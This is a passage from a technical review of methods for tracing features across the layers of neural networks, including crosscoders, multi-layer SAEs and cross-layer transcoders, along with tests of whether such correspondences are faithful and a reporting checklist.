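In their first experiment, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss. However, at large compute budgets, it needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

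Most features' decoder norms peaked at one layer and declined on either side, often so gradually that they remained substantial at most layers. The features' decoder directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they drifted substantially, even where the norms stayed high. Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on the residual stream before an MLP and on that MLP's output. Features present in both had only weakly similar directions in the two, which suggests that MLPs pass on many features in a new direction.

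All these results were preliminary. Lindsey and colleagues also caution that a gradually rising norm doesn't prove that several layers build a feature together, because one layer could produce the feature and the next could amplify it.

### Which layers a feature depends on

Decoder norms don't show which layers determine a feature's activation. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured this for crosscoders trained on eight middle layers of four language models. They set the crosscoder's input from one layer to zero and recorded S_ℓ, the average relative change in the feature's activation. The feature's functional coherence is

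Σ_ℓ S_ℓ / max_ℓ S_ℓ,

which is 1 if the activation depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends equally on all eight. In Pythia-410M, the average was about 2. The same formula applied to the decoder norms gave more than 7.

Both numbers can be right, because if the residual stream carries a feature unchanged through eight layers, the encoder can detect it at any one of them, while the decoders have to rebuild it at all eight. A feature with low functional coherence can therefore still be present in the other layers, but the crosscoder would not respond if it were missing there. For example, if the encoder reads only layer 3 and some unusual input makes the feature vanish by layer 6, the crosscoder will still include it in its reconstruction of layer 6.

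Demou and colleagues changed the crosscoder in two ways. They built every feature's weights at all layers from a common set of components, and they randomly hid 5% of the layer inputs during training while still requiring the crosscoder to rebuild every layer. They then tested how well the features classified texts in six tasks, using the F1 score (higher is better). These are the results for Pythia-410M:

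| Method | Functional coherence | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | not applicable | 65.0 |
| Standard crosscoder | about 2 | 47.4 |
| Common components | about 2 | 74.3 |
| Common components and hidden layers | about 4 | 68.1 |

Hiding layers doubled functional coherence but made the features worse at classifying texts. The doubling is unsurprising because the measure also works by hiding layers. The common components produced the improvement over standard crosscoders and left functional coherence unchanged, so a feature that depends on more layers is not necessarily more useful. These results come from a single training run for each method.

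### Sharing directions instead of activations

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one ordinary SAE on the residual stream of every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. Unlike in a crosscoder, each feature has the same encoder and decoder directions at every layer and an activation that can differ between layers. The analyst can therefore see at which layers a feature is active for a particular token, which isn't possible with a crosscoder because each feature has a single activation shared by all layers.

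Lawson and colleagues found that individual features were active at many layers over 10 million tokens, but often at only one layer for a single token or prompt. The variance in the layer at which a feature was active was about a hundred times greater across tokens than within one token. They had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on in later layers.

Drifting directions could explain this, since a feature that rotates between layers would stop matching its fixed encoder direction. Lawson and colleagues tested this by using the tuned lens to align the layers more closely before encoding them, and the pattern remained. This makes drift a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the tuned lens aligns layers for predicting the model's output and may not align other features.

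*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces RouteSAE, which also uses one SAE for all layers but encodes only one layer per token. A router adds up the token's vectors from the candidate layers, multiplies the sum by a small matrix and applies a softmax to get one probability per layer. The SAE receives the vector from the most probable layer, multiplied by that probability so that the router can learn along with the SAE.

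With 64 active features, RouteSAE extracted 22.5% more interpretable features from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct than an SAE trained on one layer. Learned routing may not be the main reason, because a version with random routing sometimes extracted even more. The crosscoder in the same comparison produced about 200 interpretable features, compared with more than 4,000 for RouteSAE, but Shi and colleagues warn that their activation threshold may have been unsuitable for crosscoders.

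RouteSAE collects features from many layers but provides little evidence about which features correspond across layers. If it selects layer 8 for a token, its output doesn't show whether the same features were also present at layer 9.

### Predicting what layers compute

The methods so far describe what the layers contain. A transcoder instead predicts an MLP's output from its input, using sparse features in between, so it describes what the MLP computes. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it as

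f(ℓ) = σ(E(ℓ)x(ℓ)),  ŷ(ℓ) = Σ_{k≤ℓ} D(k→ℓ)f(k),

where x(ℓ) is the residual stream, ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output, and σ sets values below a learned threshold to zero.

| Method | A feature reads | A feature helps to rebuild or predict | Same at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | All layers | All layers | Activation |
| Multi-layer SAE | Each layer separately | The layer it reads | Directions |
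| RouteSAE | One selected layer per token | The selected layer | Directions |
| Cross-layer transcoder | One fixed layer | MLP outputs from that layer on | Activation |

An analyst can replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder and trace how features affect each other and the output, but the replacement is imperfect. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on half of their test prompts.

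The main advantage of a cross-layer transcoder is that it gives shorter explanations. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the whole path to features at layer 1. This also protects against gaps in the path, where one layer's dictionary lacks the feature and the analyst can't trace it further back.

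The advantage may depend on the model. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that cross-layer and per-layer transcoders performed very similarly as replacements for the MLPs in an image transformer. Both worked well in late layers but performed worse when they replaced the MLPs at every layer.

### Shortcuts past the middle layers

Reducing a path to one feature is accurate if the layers only repeated or amplified that feature, but not if they transformed it. On the Copenhagen prompt, the per-layer transcoders also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds of feature reinforced each other. The cross-layer transcoder did not show this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the exchange also happens in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to that model's mechanism.

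The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts. Suppose the MLP at layer 5 turns "Copenhagen" into "Denmark" and the MLP at layer 9 turns "Denmark" into "Danish". A faithful transcoder would have a Copenhagen feature at layer 5 that writes "Denmark" and a Denmark feature at layer 9 that writes "Danish". A transcoder that takes the shortcut would have only the Copenhagen feature, which writes "Denmark" at layer 5 and "Danish" at layer 9. Both transcoders can predict the MLP outputs perfectly on ordinary text.

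The penalty used by Ameisen and colleagues is

λ Σᵢ tanh(c‖dᵢ‖fᵢ),

where dᵢ joins all of a feature's decoder vectors into one long vector. If every activation and every decoder vector has size 1, the faithful version has two features with ‖dᵢ‖ = 1, and the shortcut has one with ‖dᵢ‖ = √2. When c is small, the tanh is nearly linear and the shortcut costs about 1.41 units against 2. When c is large, each active feature costs about the same regardless of its norm, so the ratio is 1 to 2. Many versions of the method simply limit the number of active features, which makes the second decoder free.

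The shortcut needs a separate feature for each Danish city, whereas the faithful version can reuse one Denmark feature for all of them. But the penalty depends on how many features are active, not on the size of the dictionary, so a large dictionary can hold many shortcuts without increasing the penalty.

In this example, adding up the decoder norms, as crosscoders do, would give both versions a penalty of 2, so the penalty would no longer favor the shortcut, but it wouldn't discourage it either. Allowing features to write to only the next few layers would rule out the longest shortcuts, but it would also split up features that really do persist.

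Missing features are a particular concern in the middle layers, which are also the hardest to predict. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders for the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base. The transcoder with ten active features per layer left more than 40% of the variance unexplained in layers 15 to 19, compared with 5% to 12% in the first few layers.

Zhuo and colleagues then gave the transcoder a total of 360 active features per token and let training distribute them across layers. Most of layers 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 features each, and the last layer received 0.9 on average. Layer 3 received 13.8 even though it was easy to predict. They relate this to early features being able to write to every later layer with little extra overhead. The new distribution reduced the unexplained variance in layers 15 to 19 by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points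 and made the predictions for the last nine layers worse.

Better predictions wouldn't settle the problem, because a shortcut can also predict well. Ameisen and colleagues therefore used interventions. They removed features and measured the effects on later features, which had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence implied by their graphs. They also made the same changes to the original model and to a replacement model corrected to match it exactly on the prompt. The effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. These results support short steps in a graph much more than a feature's apparent direct effect across ten layers.

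Removing one feature at a time can miss important ones. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that most cross-layer transcoder features had no effect when removed individually, because other features compensated. On average, only about 185 features had any effect in Gemma 2 2B, and about 255 in Llama 3.2 1B.

### Sparse-to-sparse learning

Kaneko and colleagues keep a separate dictionary for each layer and train the links between neighbouring dictionaries. Each layer has a transcoder that encodes the residual stream h(t) with at most K active features and predicts the next layer's vector:

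z(t) = TopK(E(t)h(t) + b(t)),  ĥ(t+1) = D(t)z(t) + b′(t).

Training has two phases. In the first, K is 64 and each transcoder except the last learns to predict the actual vector h(t+1). The last learns to reproduce the model's output probabilities.

In the second phase, K falls to 32 and training proceeds backwards from the last layer, which again learns to reproduce the output. At each earlier layer, the procedure passes the predicted vector through the next layer's encoder, which is now frozen, and keeps the 32 largest values. This gives a predicted list of features ẑ(t+1). Training then minimises

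‖ẑ(t+1) − z(t+1)‖²,

where z(t+1) is the list that the encoder produces from the real vector. The features at layer 10, for example, learn to predict which features will be active at layer 11, and how strongly.

The links can be read from the coupling matrix

M(t) = E(t+1)D(t).

The entry in row j and column i of the matrix is the dot product of feature i's decoder direction at one layer with feature j's encoder direction at the next. Suppose feature i has decoder direction (1, 0), and the next layer has three features with encoder directions (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8) and (0, −0.5). The column for feature i is then (0.9, 0.1, 0), so 90% of its coupling goes to the first feature and 10% to the second. The matrix leaves out the biases and the selection of the largest values, so a large entry shows that one feature can influence another, but not that it does so on a particular input.

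Kaneko and colleagues measured how much of each feature's coupling went to its five strongest targets, ignoring signs. They also calculated an effective number of targets, which would be 13 if the coupling were spread evenly over 13 features. A third measure, R², is how well a linear map predicts the next layer's feature scores before the selection of the largest values. These are the results for GPT-2 Large:

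| Method | Share of five strongest targets | Effective number of targets | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-to-sparse | 0.545 | 13.2 | 0.600 |
| Crosscoder | 0.374 | 21.9 | 0.424 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.344 | 24.1 | 0.397 |
| Separate SAEs | 0.231 | 45.1 | 0.313 |
| Shared encoder | 0.207 | 51.2 | 0.286 |

Sparse-to-sparse learning had the most concentrated coupling in all eight models tested (three sizes each of GPT-2 and Pythia, plus Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B). The comparison is somewhat unfair to crosscoders, because they don't represent the correspondence between layers as coupling between neighbouring layers. A crosscoder feature's counterpart at the next layer is the same feature by definition, and its activation is computed from all the layers together.

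The shared encoder came last. It uses the same encoder at every layer, so feature 812 detects the same direction throughout the model, though each layer has its own decoder. The result shows that giving features the same number at every layer isn't enough to give them the same meaning. Kaneko and colleagues suggest that a single encoder can't fit every layer well because layers represent information differently.

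Features in GPT-2 Large were traced by following the strongest link from each layer to the next. A feature for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", had a clear successor at each step from layer 14 to layer 17, and these successors received 31%, 29% and 27% of the coupling. A feature for speech split into one for the content, which received 22% of the coupling, and one for the attribution, which received 18%. A feature for local syntax gradually lost its clear successor, as its strongest link fell from 17% to 7%.

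### How much the coupling scores show

Kaneko and colleagues warn that these scores partly overlap with the training objective, because a method trained to make each layer's features predict the next layer's will do well on measures of this predictability. They therefore use the scores to check that training worked as intended, and rely on interventions and ablations as the main independent evidence.

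Their controls show how easily a method can produce concentrated coupling. They trained a version that maps one list of features straight to the next without going through the residual stream. They also tested a baseline that simply uses h(t) as the prediction of h(t+1). These are averages over the eight models, where output KL measures how much the model's predictions change (lower is better):

| Version | Share of five strongest targets | R² | Output KL |
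|---|---|---|---|
| No change between layers | not defined | 0.323 | 0.208 |
| Direct map between features | 0.766 | 0.309 | 0.185 |
| Sparse-to-sparse | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.048 |

The direct map had the most concentrated coupling, but it predicted the next layer no better than assuming that nothing changed. A high share of coupling in the five strongest targets is therefore weak evidence of correspondence by itself.

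The shares are also surprisingly large. GPT-2 Large's residual stream has 1,280 dimensions, and each dictionary has 20,480 features, 16 times as many. Two random directions in that space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.02, which adds up to roughly 450 over the whole dictionary. Five perfect matches would add only 5, or about 1% of the total, yet even separate SAEs had a share of 23%. Kaneko and colleagues don't discuss this gap. A few encoder vectors may be much longer than the rest, which could explain it because the matrix doesn't correct for length. The same few features could then be the strongest targets of many others, and the coupling would be concentrated but not specific.

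A small test of whether paired features share a meaning counts against that explanation. Kaneko and colleagues sampled 50 features at layer 17 for each method and paired each with its strongest target. One language model described the features, and another judged whether the two descriptions in each pair referred to the same concept. It judged that they did for 72% of the sparse-to-sparse pairs, 48% of the pairs from SAEs trained to preserve the model's output, and 2% of random pairs. So many sparse-to-sparse pairs would be unlikely to share a meaning if most features had the same few targets.

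Kaneko and colleagues also tested whether the improvement came from the new objective or from the extra training. Starting from the same first-phase model in GPT-2 Large, they ran the second phase with the original objective of predicting the next vector. The share of the five strongest targets was 0.314, compared with 0.545 under the new objective, and R² was 0.374, compared with 0.600. Predicting features therefore caused most of the improvement, while the unexplained variance in the predicted vectors rose only from 13.7% to 14.2%.

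The method also preserves the model's behaviour fairly well. Replacing the residual stream with the transcoder's prediction, one layer at a time, gave an average output KL of 0.048 over the eight models, compared with 0.052 for the SAEs trained to preserve the output. Inserting the transcoders at every layer of GPT-2 Large raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 6.8%, versus 8.4% for the version that kept predicting vectors.

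In the ablation test, Kaneko and colleagues removed the one, two, four or eight most active features at a layer. This increased the output KL by 0.216 on average, compared with 0.185 for the SAEs trained to preserve the output. In GPT-2 Large, removing the most active features had 1.52 times the effect of removing features matched for activation size, so the result isn't explained only by the amount of activation removed. Pythia-160M was an exception, because the SAEs' features had the larger effect there.

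These tests show that the features matter for the output, but they don't test the links between them. A feature at layer 14 and its strongest target at layer 15 could both matter without one causing the other. A more direct test would remove the first feature from the model's real activations and check whether the second weakens.

The objective may also hide some of what changes between layers. If a layer creates a feature from information in other tokens, the previous layer's features at the same token can't predict it well. Since training goes from later layers to earlier ones, the later feature is already fixed, and the earlier layer may learn a feature that merely correlates with it. The two would look like one persistent feature, even though the later layer created the later one.

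### Features that split or combine

Joint training doesn't guarantee that a feature covers a whole concept. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each relevant feature was active on only some. Features also became more specific as the cross-layer transcoder got larger.

When a feature splits into narrower ones, a correspondence between layers can look less general than it is. If one feature links two layers for "during the war" and another does so for "during the night", neither link describes how the model handles "during" in general. Ameisen and colleagues group related features by hand, which helps but takes a lot of work. A smaller dictionary has broader features but captures less of the computation.

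A feature's effect on the next layer can also depend on other features. Suppose one feature adds 2 to a neuron's input and another subtracts 1. The total is 1, and a ReLU leaves it unchanged, but applying the ReLU to each contribution separately gives 2 and 0, which add up to 2.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measured how much this matters in TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. For each neuron in one MLP and each token, it kept only the feature with the largest contribution. With a standard crosscoder, this retained 10% of the performance that the full set of features recovered. Adding a training penalty on the smaller contributions raised the figure to 63%. A stronger penalty concentrated the computation further but halved the performance recovered by the full set.

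So a standard crosscoder can identify the same feature at two layers without showing how the first layer's features produce the second's. The paper originally aimed to use crosscoders to prove lower limits on a model's performance, but for the whole model, the errors were still too large for the proofs to guarantee anything useful.

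## Testing whether a correspondence is faithful

A convincing match between two layers may reflect the network, but it may also come from the inputs or from the matching method. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most effort and are best run in that order, since a correspondence that fails an easy test seldom needs a harder one. The first two apply only to maps, so an analyst who has matched features or whole layers without a map can start with repeated runs.

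Testing gets less attention than new methods. *Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 papers on unreliable dimensionality reduction. Many proposed new techniques, but few evaluated or interpreted them.

### Does each map fit its own layer?

A map can place inputs together that are far apart in the activations (false neighbours), or separate inputs that are close there (missing neighbours). Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours. For n inputs with k neighbours each, *Adaptive Locally Linear Embedding* (2025) gives it as

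T = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] Σ (r(i, j) − k),

where the sum runs over every input i and each of its false neighbours j. The rank r(i, j) is j's position among i's neighbours in the activations, counting the nearest as 1. A false neighbour that is really the 500th nearest therefore lowers the score much more than one that only just missed the top k. The factor in front of the sum makes the worst possible score 0.

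Here is an invented case with five inputs on a line and k = 1:

| Input | Position in layer | Position on map | Nearest in layer | Nearest on map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | B | E |
| B | 1 | −1.2 | C | C |
| C | 1.5 | −1.7 | B | B |
| D | 3 | 1.5 | E | E |
| E | 3.4 | 1 | D | D |

Only A has a false neighbour, E. In the layer, E is the furthest input from A, so its true rank is 4 and the sum is 4 − 1 = 3. The factor is 2/(5 × 1 × 6) = 1/15, so trustworthiness is 1 − 3/15 = 0.8.

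Continuity applies the same formula to missing neighbours, using their ranks on the map. A's true neighbour, B, is second nearest to A on the map, so continuity is 1 − 1/15, or about 0.93. Neighbour recall is the share of true neighbours that the map keeps, here four out of five, or 0.8. Recall does not measure how bad each mistake is. If C had been nearest to A on the map instead of E, trustworthiness would have been 0.93, but recall would still have been 0.8.

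These scores also have different chance levels. With 1,000 inputs and ten neighbours, a random layout has a recall of about 0.01 but a trustworthiness of about 0.5. A trustworthiness of 0.9 is therefore less impressive than it sounds, and the analyst should report recall next to it.

The neighbourhood size, k, also matters. Vernier, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Time-Dependent Multidimensional Projection Techniques*, used 20 sizes, from 1% to 20% of the points. On data with ten artificial clusters, the scores peaked at about 10%, the size of one cluster. Larger neighbourhoods had to include points from other clusters.

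All three measures use only the order of the distances, so high scores don't show that a map's clusters are strong. A map of Bergam and colleagues' cell data would get the same scores against their impostor dataset, even though the impostor's clusters are much weaker. The averages can also hide a small misplaced group, so it helps to score each class or group separately.

### Do the maps change when the layers do?

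Two maps can each fit their own layer reasonably well and still misrepresent the change between the layers. To check for this, the analyst first measures the change in the activations by listing each input's k nearest neighbours at both layers, then dividing the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in at least one. If an input's neighbours change from {a, b, c} to {a, b, d}, two of the four inputs appear in both lists, so the overlap is 0.5.

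*Inter-layer Information Similarity Assessment of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses this definition. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) divides by k instead, which gives 2/3 for the same input, so a report should state which definition it uses. Both definitions work for layers with different widths and axes.

The analyst then repeats the calculation with each input's neighbours on the maps and compares the results:

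| Source of the neighbours | First layer | Second layer | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | a, b, c | a, b, d | 0.5 |
| Separate maps | b, c, x | a, d, y | 0 |
| Aligned maps | a, b, z | a, b, z | 1 |

Every map in this example keeps two of the input's three true neighbours, so they all have the same recall. Yet the separate maps show a complete change of neighbours (false motion), and the aligned maps show none (false stability). Listing the inputs with the largest gap between the two overlaps is a quick way to find paths that a viewer shouldn't trust.

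Neighbours in real networks can change at very uneven rates. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) measured this in ResNet152, an image classifier. Replacing half of an image's neighbours took 20 to 30 layers in the two central blocks, but only one layer near the output. A faithful animation of this network would barely move for most of its length and then change abruptly. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) applies the same measure to transformers.

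The size of the neighbourhood, k, affects this test as well. *Inter-layer Information Similarity Assessment of Deep Neural Networks* found that every pair of layers in a small digit classifier looked more alike as k rose from 15 to 6,000. If the neighbourhood included all the other inputs, the overlap would be 1 for any two layers.

Research on dynamic projections, which map data that changes over time, has a related test. Vernier and colleagues measured how far each point moved in the data and on the map between consecutive times, then correlated the two distances. These are averages over ten datasets:

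| Method | Trustworthiness | Rank correlation of movements |
|---|---|---|
| Separate t-SNE maps | 0.921 | 0.002 |
| One t-SNE map of all times | 0.816 | 0.487 |
| Dynamic t-SNE | 0.808 | 0.192 |
| Separate UMAP maps | 0.907 | 0.089 |
| Separate PCA at each time | 0.917 | 0.453 |
| One PCA for all times | 0.904 | 0.673 |

Separate t-SNE maps had the highest trustworthiness of the nine methods tested, but their movements were practically unrelated to the movements in the data. Dynamic t-SNE did worse than a single t-SNE map on both measures, even though Rauber and colleagues designed it to reduce false motion. It was very sensitive to its settings, and on two datasets it seemed unable to find a sensible layout, so careful tuning might improve it. The comparison didn't include AlignedUMAP. One dataset followed a network's last hidden layer through training, but none followed inputs from layer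 to layer.

The correlation of movements has two drawbacks for comparing layers. It counts a flip or rotation of the whole map as movement, which partly explains the low scores for separate maps. It also requires subtracting one layer's activations from the next layer's, which makes sense only if the layers share axes, as in the residual stream. Neighbour overlap avoids both problems. The local coherence error from Joint t-SNE also avoids them, provided that the maps share an orientation. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara, 2026) describes this error as measuring changes in relative position within neighbourhoods that stayed the same.

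### Repeated runs and altered inputs

If a pattern disappears when the analyst reruns the method with another random seed, it isn't good evidence about the network. A pattern that persists may not be good evidence either, because a method can make the same mistake every time.

*Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) ran UMAP with default settings on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each, and aligned the maps with Procrustes. The maps varied much more between runs on some datasets than on others. On a dataset made of circles in three dimensions, the number of apparent clusters changed from run to run. On points drawn from a single three-dimensional Gaussian cloud, the median of 1,000 maps was almost identical to a single map, but the maps showed dense and sparse areas that the Gaussian doesn't have. UMAP was fitting accidental gaps in the sample, and every run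 reproduced them because every run used the same sample.

Agreement between runs shows only that the result doesn't depend on the seed. To test whether it depends on the sample, the analyst has to change the data by adding a little noise or leaving out some inputs. In the ensemble study, adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the overfitting without greatly affecting the quality scores, but larger amounts damaged local neighbourhoods.

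Hasan and colleagues recommend changing the data by increasing amounts and recomputing measures such as trustworthiness each time. They found that t-SNE could score well on the original data even though small changes altered the visible clusters and trajectories. They also point out that a method may tolerate noise but not outliers or missing inputs, so testing one kind of change isn't enough.

When comparing layers, the analyst should leave out the same inputs at every layer so that differences between the samples aren't mistaken for differences between the layers. For matched SAE features, the equivalent test is to retrain the SAEs from other seeds and check which matches recur.

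### Null controls

The shuffled control used for fitted maps and similarity scores can also give a p-value. For K shuffles, Gröger and colleagues define it as

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high) / (K + 1).

If none of 999 shuffles produces a score as high as the real one, p is 0.001. Because p can never be 0, the number of shuffles limits how strong the evidence can be. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers, and testing them all at an overall level of 0.05, with a simple correction for the number of tests, would require more than 20,000 shuffles. Recording only the highest score from each shuffled grid requires far fewer shuffles.

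Shuffling is valid only if the rows would be interchangeable without the correspondence. Tokens from the same document aren't interchangeable, so using one row per document is safer.

Two layers of one network nearly always pass this test, so an untrained network with the same architecture and inputs is a more useful control for them. It shows how much correspondence arises without learning. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) compared two ResNets with random weights and found that they looked at least as similar as a pretrained ResNet and its fine-tuned version. The paper attributes this to the inputs, because similar images tend to stay similar in the early layers of any network. When the paper corrected for input similarity, the score for the random pair fell to 0.43, well below that of the trained pair.

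Feature matching also needs an untrained model as a control. In an untrained transformer, the residual stream still carries each token's embedding forward, so a feature for the word "the" could have an excellent match at every layer even though the model has learned nothing. If 60% of features have a match in the trained model and 50% do in the untrained one, most of the matches may have little to do with learning.

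The method of randomising the weights can affect the comparison. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, drew random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix. They also tested the untrained models, which on some measures differed more from the trained models than the models with matched random weights did. Matching the size of the weights is the better control for layer comparisons because it is more likely to keep the growth of the residual stream realistic.

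### Planted correspondences

Null controls estimate how often a method finds matches that aren't there. The analyst can test whether it detects real ones by planting a known correspondence.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, used two such checks on SAEs for vision encoders, networks that turn images into vectors. For the first, Li copied an SAE and shuffled its features. Li also divided each feature's decoder direction by some factor and multiplied its encoder weights by the same factor, so that every feature still did the same thing. The method passed by recovering the original order, and all 640 sampled pairs also passed the causal test described below.

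The second copy kept every decoder direction but gave each feature another feature's encoder. Each pair still had a decoder cosine of 1, but its two features were active on different parts of the images. None of the 640 pairs passed, though a method that compares only decoder directions would have accepted all of them.

An analyst can test a method for matching layers by planting known changes. One test is to copy a layer, rotate the copy, and move 100 chosen inputs from one cluster to another. A faithful method should identify those 100 inputs, and no others, as having moved. To test feature matching, the analyst can add a few invented features to the second layer only and check that the method leaves them unmatched. Planted changes are usually simpler than real ones, so passing these tests is necessary but not sufficient to show that a method is faithful.

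### Causal tests

All the tests so far examine patterns in activations. A causal test changes the network while it runs. If feature A at layer 10 corresponds to feature B at layer 11, removing A should weaken B and leave most other features alone. The analyst should write down the expected effect before running the test, since removing almost anything will change some feature.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) did this at scale in a model of gene activity in cells. It switched off 4,065 SAE features at layer 5 one at a time, on 20 cells, and recorded which features responded at layers 6, 11 and 17. It kept a link if the average change was more than half a standard deviation and consistent enough across the data. Storing the results of the unmodified runs cut the estimated computing time from about 20 days to 17.7 hours on one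 Apple M2 Max chip.

Removing A from the residual stream doesn't by itself show whether the stream carries the feature forward or layer 11 computes it again. A can affect B directly through the stream or through layer 11, which reads the stream and adds its output to it. The analyst can separate these routes by blocking one at a time. To block the direct route, they remove A from the stream but hold layer 11's output at its original value. To block the route through layer 11, they remove A only from the copy of the stream that layer 11 reads.

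Suppose B has an activation of 3, of which 2 comes directly from A through the stream and 1 comes from layer 11's output. Ignoring the SAE's bias and threshold, B's activation after each removal is:

| A removed from | If layer 11 computes its part from A | If layer 11 uses other information |
|---|---|---|
| The direct route | 1 | 1 |
| What layer 11 reads | 2 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 1 |

If B stays at 3 no matter what the analyst removes, layer 11 has probably computed B from something other than A. For example, attention may have copied the feature from another token. The analyst can test for this by removing A at every token, not just the one where B is active.

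Laptev and colleagues measured the effect of a removal as 1 − (new activation / old activation), which is 0.67 if B falls from 3 to 1. When they removed a predecessor from the previous layer's stream, they blocked both routes at once, as in the last row of the table, so their result doesn't show which route mattered.

If removing A doesn't change B, A may still have contributed to it, because other features can compensate. Laptev and colleagues also weakened features by varying amounts instead of removing them. The effect didn't grow in proportion to the weakening, which they take as a sign that other pathways still carried the information. A useful second test is to add A where it was absent and check whether B appears.

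Adding a feature to an activation requires the correct sign. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matched learned directions to the known true features of a small model by absolute cosine, which ignores sign. In one check, the matching direction pointed the opposite way, with a weight of −0.82. The first version of the code therefore pushed the activation in the wrong direction, and a ReLU set the result to zero. The measured effect was exactly 0, even though the match was real.

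Another test compares the two features' effects on the network's output. Li removed a feature, separately removed its match in an SAE trained from another seed, and recorded how each removal changed the output. The pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the encoder, the layer and the size of the SAE. None passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. At layer 6 of the DINOv2 encoder, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though their SAE encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7.

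Li's pairs came from the same layer, and the test is harder to interpret when A and B come from different layers. Removing A at layer 10 changes what layer 11 computes, but removing B after layer 11 doesn't. A true counterpart could therefore fail the test, so a pass is more informative than a failure.

Since running the later layers for every feature takes a lot of computation, Li also tried a cheaper screen, which compares what two features add to the activations at their own layer. Its error is

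1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the features' activations over all tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall activation sizes. With r = 1 and both cosines at 0.95, the error is about 0.2, and the pair passes at a limit of 0.25. If ρ falls to 0.8, the error rises to 0.48 and the pair fails, although the directions are as close as before.

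The screen and the full test gave different results on only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, so most pairs in that experiment didn't need the full test. One of the exceptions had a screening error of 0.18 but an output error of 0.45, and the disagreement persisted on new images.

### Scores and labels that prove little

A method will usually do well on the quantity it was trained to optimise. AlignedUMAP penalises movement, so small movements don't show that its alignment is right. t-SNE and UMAP are designed to preserve neighbours, which gives them an advantage on trustworthiness over methods that preserve distances. The correspondence scores of Kaneko and colleagues have the same problem. A fair evaluation needs new inputs, a measure the method didn't optimise, and a trivial baseline like the one that did at least as well as SAE Match in the layer-skipping test.

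Labels written by a language model are also weak evidence, because two features at different layers could get the same accurate label without any learned computation linking them. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature, then scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random models, especially the larger ones. Features from the random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, which made them easy to describe.

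Some measures separate trained networks from random ones better than others. *SAEBench* (2025) found that SAEs from a trained model did much better than those from a random model at sparse probing, which predicts a property from a few features, but their label scores were only slightly better. On targeted probe perturbation, the random model's SAEs scored higher. *SAEBench* cautions that its measures weren't designed for comparing different models. Before relying on any measure, an analyst should check that it separates the trained network from an untrained one.

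If labels are the only practical way to compare many features, the control should pair each feature with its second- or third-best candidate match instead of a random feature. Random pairs are easy to reject because they usually concern unrelated topics. The closer pairs would show whether comparing labels is enough to distinguish a feature's counterpart from a merely related feature.

### Reporting checklist

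- The inputs, recording points, pooling, centring and scaling, and the number of inputs used for fitting and testing.
- For each map, trustworthiness, continuity and neighbour recall at several values of k, with results for small groups as well as the average.
- The neighbour overlap between layers in the activations and on the maps, with the definition and k.
- How the result varies with the random seed, added noise and the choice of inputs.
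- The same analysis on shuffled pairs and on an untrained network, including any search for the best layer or setting.
- How many planted correspondences the method found, and how many false ones it reported.
- The matching rule and threshold, and the share of features left unmatched.
- For causal claims, the predicted effect, the route and tokens changed, the observed effect, and the effect of removing a random direction of the same size.
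- Which scores the method was trained to optimise, and how a trivial baseline did on the others.
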